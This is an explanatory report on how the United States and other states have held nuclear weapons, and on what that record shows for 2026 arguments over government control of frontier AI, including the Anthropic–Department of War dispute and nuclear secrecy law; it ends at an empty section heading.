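# Government custody of nuclear technology as evidence about state stewardship of AI

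## How have governments held nuclear technology, and why does it matter for AI?

The United States exploded the first nuclear weapon in July 1945, and only governments have owned such weapons since. Nine states have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Governments have also owned nearly all the plants that make the explosive material. People who disagree about whether states should control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) cite this record and draw opposite conclusions from it.

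In this report, custody means legal and physical control of a technology: owning it, guarding it and deciding on its use. Stewardship means how well the custodian handles the technology, judged by safety, honesty, restraint and accountability. A government can have complete custody and still be a poor steward, so evidence of custody is not evidence of good stewardship.

### Bombs, reactors and the material they need

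When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, or fissions, into two lighter nuclei, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons that can split more nuclei. In a reactor, operators hold this chain reaction steady, so that each fission causes on average one more and the fuel gives off heat for years. In a bomb, conventional explosives drive the material together, and the reaction grows rapidly for about a millionth of a second before the bomb blows itself apart. Anders, Holl and colleagues (1983), in *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program*, describe the two designs of 1945: a uranium "gun" bomb, which the United States dropped on Hiroshima, and a plutonium "implosion" bomb, which it dropped on Nagasaki. Hydrogen bombs, developed later, use a fission explosion to set off a much larger one.

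The hard part of building a nuclear weapon is making the material. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically the same and little more than one per cent heavier, so a plant has to separate the two by that small difference in weight, repeating the process many times. Most power reactors run on 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers want about 90 per cent. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors make it from uranium-238, and chemists then have to extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) puts about 80 per cent of American wartime spending on the bomb at the two sites that made the material, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the bomb, accounted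 for 4 per cent. Whoever controls a few very large factories therefore controls the weapon, and American lawmakers focused their legal controls on those factories after the war.

### Who held the American bomb

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, belonged to the US Army, whose engineers took over a smaller research effort and expanded it under General Leslie Groves. It employed around 125,000 people at its peak and cost some $2 billion, which by Wellerstein's account was five times the estimate that President Franklin Roosevelt had approved. But contractors ran most of the plants. Daniel Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, explains in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* that the government lacked the technical and managerial capacity, so Roosevelt enlisted companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide to do the work under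 federal supervision. The University of California ran Los Alamos. Three days before the first test, Groves's deputy signed a receipt for the plutonium, which the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) treats as the first formal transfer of a weapon's nuclear parts from the scientists to the Army.

After the war, Congress had to decide who would control the nuclear program. An early bill, which failed, would have let serving military officers sit on the governing board and fill the top administrative posts. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes a sometimes bitter debate between those who wanted the Army to stay in charge and those who thought military control was foreign to American traditions, with Groves objecting to civilian custody of the bombs. The supporters of civilian control won, and President Harry Truman signed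 the resulting act on 1 August 1946.

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. It made the AEC the sole owner of every plant that could produce fissionable material, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. All fissionable material also became AEC property, including any that private laboratories later produced, though the AEC could lend it out for research or medicine. Weapons information became secret by default, under a category called Restricted Data.

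Congress gave contractors and the armed forces roles within the civilian state monopoly. The AEC could hire contractors to operate its plants, so the wartime companies and universities could stay. A serving officer had to head the AEC's weapons division, and a Military Liaison Committee could take its objections to the service secretaries, who could take them to the President.

### The quarrel over custody

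The AEC took over on 1 January 1947, and the armed forces began asking for the bombs almost at once. In May 1948 the liaison committee defined custody. By the Department of Defense's account, it meant accounting for the weapons, guarding them, inspecting them, repairing them where the custodian could, making them available for training, and making them available to scientists who wanted to study and improve them. The list did not include deciding to use a weapon. The military's request left that decision with Truman, who had reserved it to himself after Nagasaki, as the website The President and the Bomb recounts in *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*.

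Military officers made a practical case for taking custody of nuclear weapons. They argued that crews needed practice handling, assembling and repairing a weapon before using it in battle. They also wanted a single chain of command from the President to the unit that would fight, because divided control could cause confusion about who must act. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, answered that the weapons of the day were delicate and needed constant testing by the people who understood them, which soldiers could not do. A constitutional argument for keeping such weapons in civilian hands also lay behind the technical one.

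The dispute over whether the military or the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) should hold the bomb came to a head on 21 July 1948, four weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, at a fifteen-minute White House meeting. The military's first reason, according to the diary entry in the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House* (1948), was that whoever had to deliver the bomb should also hold it. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, told Truman that the technical points were secondary to a broad policy question that a President had to settle. Lilienthal's own notes, in the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948), record the Secretary of the Army complaining that 98 per cent of atomic energy money was going on weapons, which made no sense if nobody was going to use them. Lilienthal thought this was unlikely to have reassured a President who was wondering whether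 to trust the military with the bomb. His notes should be read as the winner's account, but there is no doubt that the AEC kept custody.

Truman refused to give the military custody of the weapons. In a public statement on 24 July, he called the whole programme, including custody, a proper function of the civil authorities (Truman Library, 1948). The statement also described the government as holding the material and the plants "in trust" while leading industrial and research organisations ran them under contract. His formal letter to James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, was more practical. It cited public policy, but also the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements and the general world situation. Forrestal came away believing that Truman might reconsider after the autumn election.

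### How the bombs moved to the armed forces

The principle began to weaken in less than two years, and even before then it was only loosely followed in practice. The AEC did not have enough staff to look after its own stockpile. According to the Department of Defense, one permanent storage site, code-named Baker, had eleven AEC employees and about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons under AEC supervision. By 1950 soldiers were already doing the work Bradbury had said they could not do, so his objection was largely out of date.

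In the summer of 1950, after the Korean War broke out, Truman let the armed forces take the bombs' non-nuclear parts to Britain so that only the nuclear cores would have to cross the Atlantic in an emergency. In April 1951 he also approved the transfer of a small number of cores, which the Air Force moved to Guam. The AEC's new chairman, Gordon Dean, heard of the request indirectly, telephoned the White House, and found that Truman had already decided. By then, at least one commissioner considered AEC custody "an empty concept".

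Custody of the remaining weapons passed to the military in steps. In September 1952 Truman accepted that the military should hold all weapons stationed abroad and as many at home as readiness required. In February 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower ordered the AEC to hand over the last weapons it held at dispersed bases, which were the most powerful ones. That put roughly four-fifths of the stockpile in military hands and left the AEC with a reserve. By 1966 the reserve was down to about 6 per cent of the stockpile, and the AEC proposed to give it up, noting that this would save 36 posts and $293,000 a year. President Lyndon Johnson agreed in February 1967.

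The Department of Defense describes a bitter dispute that ended in harmony. That account may be biased, since the department got the weapons, but its explanation is still a good one. Once warheads sat on top of missiles in silos and submarines, and leaders had minutes to decide instead of hours, a civilian custodian with a separate set of keys was an obstacle to the readiness the force existed to provide. No one ever repealed the 1948 principle of civilian custody, but successive presidents gave it up piece by piece as technology and strategy made it inconvenient.

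The United States stretched the idea of custody further in Europe. Under arrangements that NATO adopted from 1957, allied squadrons could keep a few American nuclear weapons on or in their own aircraft, with an American custodian standing by. The rule was that an ally should have to use force to get at a weapon without authorisation. In 1960 Chet Holifield, acting chairman of the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy, conceded that this might count as custody while the plane was on the ground, but doubted that it could once the plane took off.

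### Private reactors, public fuel

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, the U.S. Congress let private companies build and own reactors under licence from the AEC. Holl, Anders and Buck (1985), in *The United States' Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, credit the Act with creating a private power industry. But the United States still owned the enriched uranium inside the reactors. Utilities paid the government to use it, could not acquire title to it, and could receive it only on terms that would keep any user from building a weapon. Congress did not allow private ownership of the fuel until 1964.

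The AEC lasted until 1975. Congress then gave its licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the weapons complex to a short-lived energy agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Since 2000, a branch of that department, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), has designed, built and maintained the warheads. The armed forces hold the finished warheads, and only the President can order their use.

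Contractors still operate all eight of NNSA's laboratories, plants and sites, on a model that dates from the Army's wartime contracts, according to the agency's *National Nuclear Security Administration System of Management and Operating Contracts*. Poneman counts more than 95,000 contractors across the Department of Energy's laboratories, supervised ("at least theoretically!") by some 14,000 federal officials. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) names the engineering firm Bechtel, the University of California and two other companies as the partners behind Livermore, the country's second weapons design laboratory. In August NNSA (2026) extended a private company's contract to run the Savannah River Site, in South Carolina, at an estimated $2.3 billion. The "state custody" of the American bomb that people cite for praise or blame was therefore an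 arrangement in which private employees ran most of what the state owned, which was nearly everything.

### The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China

The Soviet Union had no private sector to bring in. Stalin put the bomb project under a committee chaired by Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, and prisoners did much of the building. From 1953 the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was given a deliberately dull name, made the warheads, and a special directorate of the Defence Ministry came to store them. Russia keeps a similar division today between Rosatom, a state corporation, and the military.

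The Ministry of Supply built Britain's first atomic bomb and tested it in 1952. Weapons work moved to a public Atomic Energy Authority in 1954 and to the Ministry of Defence in 1973. In 1993 the government brought in a private consortium to run the weapons factories, and in 2021 it resumed running them itself.

In 1945, France founded its Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body that built the bomb France tested in 1960. The commission's military division still designs and makes the country's warheads. The armed forces carry them, and only the president can order their use.

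A machine-building ministry ran China's nuclear programme, supervised from 1962 by a committee under Premier Zhou Enlai. China tested its first bomb in 1964. The Central Military Commission, which the Communist Party's leader normally chairs, commands the nuclear forces. For decades China stored most of its warheads separately from its missiles.

None of these four had a public fight over custody like the American one of 1946 to 1948. Much of what outsiders know about how any state has held these weapons comes from American files, so generalisations about "governments" may rest heavily on one country's records.

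### Who holds frontier AI

In late 2026, private companies, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build and own frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and mostly decide who may use it. Poneman argued in 2024 that a simple "Manhattan Project for AI" would not work because the people, the intellectual property and the investment are all in the private sector. Poneman still wants a comprehensive AI law modeled on the 1954 Act. AI is often compared to nuclear weapons because many people expect it to shift the balance of power between states, as the bomb did, and to be dangerous enough that someone must be accountable for it. Nuclear weapons are the obvious case of governments taking control of such a technology and keeping it. But the American government never had to take the bomb away from anyone, since it had paid for the plants and owned them from the start.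 To have the same control over frontier AI, it would have to take it from companies that already have it.

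## Who cites the nuclear record in arguments about AI, and to show what?

The American government has never seized an AI company, but in early 2026 it tried to make one sell on the government's terms. Many of the recent arguments comparing AI with the bomb started as comments on that dispute.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use let the department analyse foreign intelligence and mount offensive cyber operations with Claude, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines would pick and kill targets without a human decision. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*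 (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, lists among the undisputed facts that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see directly how the department was using the model.

That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with surveillance. He also repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Amodei that the concerns were understandable but that the department had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days. If it refused, he would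 designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts for fear of spying or sabotage. Or he might treat the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it, and invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth made the designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. He relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which have since disagreed.

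Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had no real grounds for expecting sabotage. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its case rested on distrust of the company. Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier. Thayer (2026), speaking for the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

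The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to that worry, and in April it declined to suspend the designation under the other law. The judges weighed a financial loss to one company against the prospect of courts managing military AI purchases during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected the claim of retaliation.

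For now, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

In the same months, Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the government should own half of the large AI companies, and senior Trump administration officials reportedly held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or a cut of the profits. The administration had already taken stakes in a dozen companies over the previous year, including Intel and U.S. Steel. Adam Thierer describes Sanders's proposal and the talks in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government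 Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships "soft" nationalisation.

### Will they, may they, and would they do it well?

People who bring nuclear weapons into this debate make at least one of three claims, and often slide between them within a paragraph:

- **Prediction:** governments will take control of frontier AI.
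- **Entitlement:** governments have the right to take control of it.
- **Competence:** governments would handle it well.

Whether states will take control of AI from companies depends on what states want and what they can force companies to do. Nuclear custody is only a loose precedent for this, because no company owned the bomb before the government did. Whether states are entitled to take control is a question of political principle, about elections, property and who may use force, and an elected government can make terrible decisions that it has every right to make.

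Only the competence claim depends on the record of stewardship, meaning the accidents, the secrecy, the harm to the public and the decades without nuclear war. Evidence that no state would tolerate a private nuclear arsenal does not show whether the state's own arsenal was safe. Most of the well-known nuclear comparisons support the prediction or the entitlement claim, but readers credit them with supporting the competence claim too.

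### The defenders of state control

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, asked readers to imagine "if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise". The remark comes from *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, and the argument around it runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, will transform military power, and a lead of a few months could decide a conflict.
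2. Private companies cannot protect it from Chinese spies, and competition pushes them to neglect safety.
3. No chief executive or charity board should command a weapon like that.
4. Courts, constitutions and military norms have restrained government power for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them.
5. So the American government has to lead the work, perhaps through contracts or a joint venture and not necessarily through ownership.

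Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive and expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. But he also makes a claim about entitlement in his point about chief executives, and one about competence in his point about institutions. He writes that only one chain of command has proved itself up to the task, which is a claim about the nuclear record, but he offers almost nothing from that record to support it. The nuclear history he does tell is mostly unflattering. Officials took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for early reactor research, and for months more they ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible. Neither Congress nor the Vice President knew about the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner would not want to repeat that secrecy, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the leaders of an AI project.

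He is more candid about safety than many people who quote him. He is not confident that a government project would be competent, and thinks only that leaving the matter to startups would be worse. This comparative claim is probably the most defensible version of the competence claim, but it is hard to test against nuclear history because private companies never held the weapons.

Days after Hegseth's announcement, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, asked what would follow if Amodei was right to liken AI to nuclear weapons. In a passage that Gruber (2026) quotes, Thompson starts from the view that international law rests on power, and gives the example that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea. He argues that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have every incentive to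 destroy it. In his view, a company whose AI matters as much as nuclear weapons is building a power base that could rival the military. He concludes that Anthropic could either accept a subordinate position and leave decisions to Congress and the President, or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), Thompson presented this as description and did not endorse how the department had behaved. But Gruber took it as a case against rule by corporations, and the journalist Nilay Patel called it a case for fascism. Both readings have some basis, because Thompson also stressed that voters elect the President and nobody elected Amodei. That is an argument about entitlement, not competence, so it would be just as strong if the government had managed its nuclear weapons appallingly.

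The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, agreed with Thompson and added a theory of the state. He argued that a state that loses its monopoly on force can no longer make laws or protect anyone, which is why Americans may own guns but not tanks with working cannon, let alone nuclear bombs. People in the AI industry expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear bomb, so in Smith's view a company that demands full control of it is in effect demanding to own one. He concluded that any state would inevitably try to seize control, and recommended that the companies submit.

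Smith disliked Hegseth's style, thought the administration lawless and counted Amodei as a friend. He reached his conclusion anyway, because his argument does not require the government to be good at controlling AI. It does rely on a forecast that AI will become a superweapon. Thompson granted that current models were nowhere near rivalling the military, and a state has a weaker claim to control a technology that may become a superweapon than one that already is. Smith also worried that an angry teenager might use an AI agent to obtain an engineered virus. That worry concerns access to the finished product, so it is more a reason to license or monitor users, as governments do with guns, than to change who owns the companies.

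In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Erik Torenberg (2026), of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, turns the comparison into a thought experiment. The reader is Truman in mid-1945, facing an invasion of Japan that might produce millions of casualties. A private firm called McBombalds has built the atomic bomb and will sell Truman one, but with a switch that disarms it near any population centre. The firm keeps its own arsenal, which it can use without that restriction, and assures him that its executives are trustworthy.

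The story is effective because most people would want Truman to refuse those terms. But it depends on the McBombalds switch, and Anthropic had no equivalent in the real dispute. The District Court found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the military had deployed it. A closer version would have Truman buying a bomb under a contract that limited where he could drop it. The appeals court's majority gave Torenberg some support in September, because it thought the military could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build its preferences into the model.

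Torenberg is also one of the few defenders to mention the stewardship record. He notes that nuclear weapons have not destroyed humanity in 80 years, but adds that this does not prove that governments could keep AI from doing so, or even that they have succeeded with nuclear weapons. His argument then rests on demanding that critics say who else deserves the power. That is a fair challenge, but it puts the burden of proof on the critics and does not show that the state has earned the power.

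The left has its own version of the argument. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy oligarchs. It cites a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), published three days later, argues that the owners should get no compensation. Ackerman treats the matter as one of sovereignty, in which the people must win, so his case is mainly about who is entitled to control AI. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use to get Claude without its limits on surveillance. A government with that power could also remove restrictions that Ackerman would presumably want to keep.

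### "Nobody is qualified"

In March, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, replied to both Thompson and Aschenbrenner in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Patel 2026). He agrees that it is crazy to entrust superintelligence to private companies, but denies that this makes the Pentagon or the White House any better. "Nobody is qualified to steward the development of superintelligence," he writes.

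Patel supports this direct challenge to the competence claim with evidence of how governments have behaved. After 2001, the National Security Agency collected nearly every American's phone records for years with secret court approval, justifying this with a law that let it collect records "relevant" to an investigation. Patel also estimates that using AI to process footage from America's 100 million surveillance cameras, at one frame every ten seconds, would cost about $30 billion a year at early 2026 prices. If the price of a given level of AI keeps falling tenfold each year, the annual cost would fall to $300 million within two years. A shortage of staff would then no longer stop a government from watching everyone.

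Patel does not think the military had to accept Anthropic's terms. If he were Defense Secretary, he would probably have turned the deal down, just as he would not let Elon Musk reserve the right to switch off Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, during a war Musk thought illegal. He objects to the attempt to ruin a company for refusing to sell. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted by Noahpinion, similarly argued that the government could cancel the contract and explain why, but should leave the company alone.

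Patel worries about regulation for similar reasons. Anthropic has suggested that rules for the most advanced AI may need to resemble those for nuclear energy or finance. Patel replies that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that an ambitious leader could use them against any model that refused an order. He would ban particular destructive uses of AI, including by governments. He thinks societies handled industrialisation this way, and that industrialisation is a closer parallel to AI than the bomb is.

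Patel still takes two lessons from nuclear history. One comes from Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false and did not pass it up the chain of command. Patel fears that perfectly obedient AI systems would leave no room for someone like Petrov. The other comes from the norm against using nuclear weapons in war, which he offers as a model for a norm against AI surveillance. Neither lesson is about the merits of government custody itself, since Petrov was a state employee who departed from the state's procedure, and a norm against using a weapon applies to whoever holds it.

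Patel's answer to Torenberg's question about who should have the power instead is that nobody should have all of it. He expects many competing companies to build AI of similar strength, so that no single firm becomes a rival to the state. If he believed that only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, he would agree that it must not be a private company. His disagreement with the defenders is therefore largely about how the AI industry will develop, which nuclear history cannot settle.

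### The critics of state control

Libertarians and free-market think tanks make the most sweeping case against state control, and most of them do not use the nuclear record to make it. Thierer's essay is a good example. He argues, in effect:

1. When government owns or steers an industry, officials choose which firms and ideas succeed, and competition no longer does.
2. Firms then work at pleasing officials, and regulators come to protect the firms they oversee.
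3. AI is an information technology, so officials with a stake in it gain leverage over what people can read and say.
4. So government should reject every form of nationalisation, hard or soft, and rely on general taxes and laws.

Thierer's evidence comes from airlines, broadcasting and recent equity stakes. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter put in charge of the agency that set American airline routes and fares, found it so captured by the airlines that he helped to abolish it. The Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. These cases bear on how governments behave as owners, and the U.S. Steel share is a recent example of the kind of stake now under discussion. But none of them involved a technology that could destroy a city, so a defender of state control can reply that it is justified only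 in exceptional cases. Thierer does not discuss nuclear weapons, the most obvious such case.

Other critics argue in similarly general terms. Mises Wire's *The Threats of AI Come from the State* argues from the nature of the state, which it says holds a monopoly on force and tries to extend its power with every new tool. It concludes that AI experts who worry about "bad actors" overlook the state, which has the worst record of any. *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization*, from the technology trade group NetChoice, credits American success to letting companies innovate without asking permission. Neither relies on what governments did with nuclear weapons or on what libertarian theorists have written about private ownership of them.

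James Erwin, of the campaign group Americans for Tax Reform, uses nuclear harms to argue against nationalizing AI. In 2023, some experts proposed the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with its mix of public ownership and private operation, as a model for AI. Erwin's article in The Hill, *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, calls the AEC a cautionary tale because the agency put weapons ahead of cheap electricity, tested bombs in the desert near Las Vegas and lied about it, and made islands near Bikini Atoll uninhabitable. By the 1970s, its environmental record had discredited it so badly that Congress abolished it.

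This evidence is relevant to the competence claim because it concerns what a state custodian did with a dangerous technology. Erwin's charges about the lies and the ruined islands are serious, but his suggestions that nuclear electricity could have become almost free and that the tests may have given John Wayne cancer are much weaker. He also blames the state for depriving Americans of cheap nuclear power, then lists it among the benefits they would have missed by relying on the state. And he uses the example to argue that government is both unsafe and slow, although the AEC was dangerous partly because it rushed to build and test weapons.

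The nuclear record contains stronger evidence for the critics than most of them use. Erwin could argue more fully that a government with nearly complete custody of nuclear technology, legal secrecy and a military rival harmed its own citizens and hid it, and that a government holding frontier AI would have the same incentives and better means of concealment. This argument would not depend on a general theory that the state is bad at business.

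Some opponents of nationalisation also praise parts of nuclear history. TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarises an essay by the economist Tyler Cowen, who accepts that top-down control worked for the Manhattan Project. He opposes nationalising AI because private firms built the strongest models, even in China. An essay in The National Interest (2025), like Poneman, praises the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as a model of clear central regulation that encouraged commercial development. Both judgements are about production and growth, and neither bears on stewardship.

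### Accelerationists on both sides

Many accelerationists, who want AI developed faster and with few government restraints, side with the critics. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, has warned that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of corporations and government that is already under way, and the R Street Institute quotes him approvingly. But the administration he advises blacklisted a company for refusing its terms, and some administration officials were discussing stakes in other companies.

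The split arises because accelerationists want both freedom for companies and American military superiority. These goals usually go together, but accelerationists have to choose between them when a company refuses the military. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, has warned his industry that it will provoke nationalisation if it eliminates white-collar jobs and also spurns the armed forces. Torenberg chose the state, though he had little confidence in it as a steward. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the firm where Torenberg works, has cited nuclear history as a warning against government control. He said Biden administration officials told him that the state had once classified whole areas of physics and could do the same to AI.

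## What did nuclear secrecy protect, and what did it hide?

The American government has an unusual legal power to keep science secret. Congress created it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it in the Act of 1954.

### Secret from birth

Government information is ordinarily open until an authorised official decides that releasing it would damage national security, marks it, and says how long it should stay secret. In *Removing Knowledge*, the historian of science Peter Galison (2004) counts just over 4,000 people in the American government who could make that first decision in 2001.

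No official has to decide to classify Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines it to include all information about how to design, make or use atomic weapons, how to produce enriched uranium and plutonium, and how to get energy from them. Information that fits this definition is secret as soon as someone writes it down, even if that person has never worked for the government, and it stays secret until officials release it. Galison gives the example of someone without a security clearance who thinks of a new way to set off a hydrogen bomb and writes it down. Strictly speaking, the law forbids them to keep the note.

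Lawyers call such information "born secret", although the Act does not use the phrase. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in Physics World, says only that the statute is open to that interpretation. To convict someone of passing on Restricted Data, prosecutors must show that the person meant to injure the United States or had reason to believe that the information would help someone else do so. But Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law. Officials last classified privately generated information in 2001, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which considers the policy constitutionally questionable.

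New ways of separating uranium are an exception. Companies and universities can work on one openly until it shows "reasonable potential" for producing useful quantities, when it becomes Restricted Data. The Department of Energy allows this because it needs outsiders to develop the technology. Galison points out that by the time a method is restricted, articles about it are already public, and skilled operators and graduate students already know how it works.

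### Were whole areas of physics classified?

Andreessen described his meetings in a December 2024 interview with Bari Weiss, The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He said he had told officials that they could not restrict AI because the mathematics was already public. He said they then brought up the classified physics and added that whole branches had gone dark and stopped advancing. In January he gave the New York Times a shorter version, reproduced in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*, which kept the claim about entire areas of physics but did not mention that branches had stopped advancing.

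TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) noted that it is not clear who said this to Andreessen or how they remember it. His firm had said that July that it met White House officials including Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser (Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes the podcast), but that does not show that either of them made the remark.

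Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, met Andreessen once. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, the journalist Ezra Klein (2025) played him a recording of Andreessen, and Buchanan disputed the claim that officials wanted only two or three AI companies. He remembered discussing startups and competition, and cited the administration's orders encouraging the government to buy from many suppliers. He also cited a 2024 government report that found no evidence yet to justify restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is a good rebuttal of Andreessen's description of the policy, but Klein did not ask about the physics remark. David Sacks called Andreessen's account "true" in March 2026 (MRC Free Speech America, 2026), but Sacks had not worked in the Biden White House. The remark about physics therefore still rests on Andreessen's word.

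Its accuracy as history is easier to judge. In 1946 officials released much of the basic chemistry and physics of uranium, thorium and polonium, but held back a great deal of technical knowledge and some basic physics. Galison gives examples of these limits. In 1950 a physicist could publish that a neutron striking plutonium-239 might release a gamma ray, but not how likely this was. The price of highly enriched uranium, about $25,000 a kilogram, stayed secret until 1955, presumably because it gave a clue to how the plants worked. The AEC released a little more every few years about electromagnetic separation, one of the wartime methods of enriching uranium. By 1952 scientists could publish engineering designs for a single unit if they did not identify it as part of the Oak Ridge plant.

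Fusion came closest to being an entirely classified field. The government kept its work on magnetic fusion reactors secret until 1958, and much of laser fusion until the 1990s, but its own scientists continued to work on both. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) that physicists from universities and national laboratories wrote the rules for laser fusion together, trying to keep the science open while withholding the weapons applications. Secret work sometimes got ahead of open research. American satellites looking for hidden Soviet nuclear tests discovered gamma-ray bursts, which are some of the most violent events in the universe.

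Nuclear physics remained a large and busy open science, so if officials said that entire branches of physics had been made secret and had stopped, they were wrong. The government withheld mostly numbers, manufacturing processes and weapon designs, plus a few narrow fields for a decade or more. The law would have let it withhold more, and Galison thinks classifiers are always tempted to, because hiding one fact tends to mean hiding related ones. But classifying a whole field gets in the way of industry and even of the government's own defence work.

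The Restricted Data rules could still apply to some AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue that if someone could retrieve bomb designs from a downloadable model, the model, or at least part of it, might count as born secret. That would give the government power over particular models, which is much narrower than the power to classify linear algebra.

### The magazine article about the hydrogen bomb

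In 1979 the government went to court to assert its power over private information. It wanted to stop *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer. Morland had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and worked out the main idea behind the hydrogen bomb, which is to use radiation from a fission explosion to compress and ignite separate fusion fuel. He wanted to show that keeping this idea secret protected very little and mainly kept citizens out of arguments about weapons.

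The Department of Energy sued. It accepted that the information was in the public domain, but argued that it was dangerous to explain together concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction with some apprehension, reasoning that a delay would harm the magazine far less than a mistaken ruling in its favour might harm everyone else.

The government dropped the case within six months. A researcher had found a weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where it sat because officials had declassified it by mistake. A newspaper in Madison had then printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur weapons historian, that explained much the same design. *The Progressive* ran the article in November. No higher court ruled on whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional. The Department of Energy declassified one sentence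 describing the idea and noted that any elaboration would be classified.

Events have not borne out Warren's fear, though I don't think it was foolish given what he could know. All five recognised nuclear powers had tested hydrogen bombs by 1979, and no state is known to have built one using Morland's article.

### What the spies took

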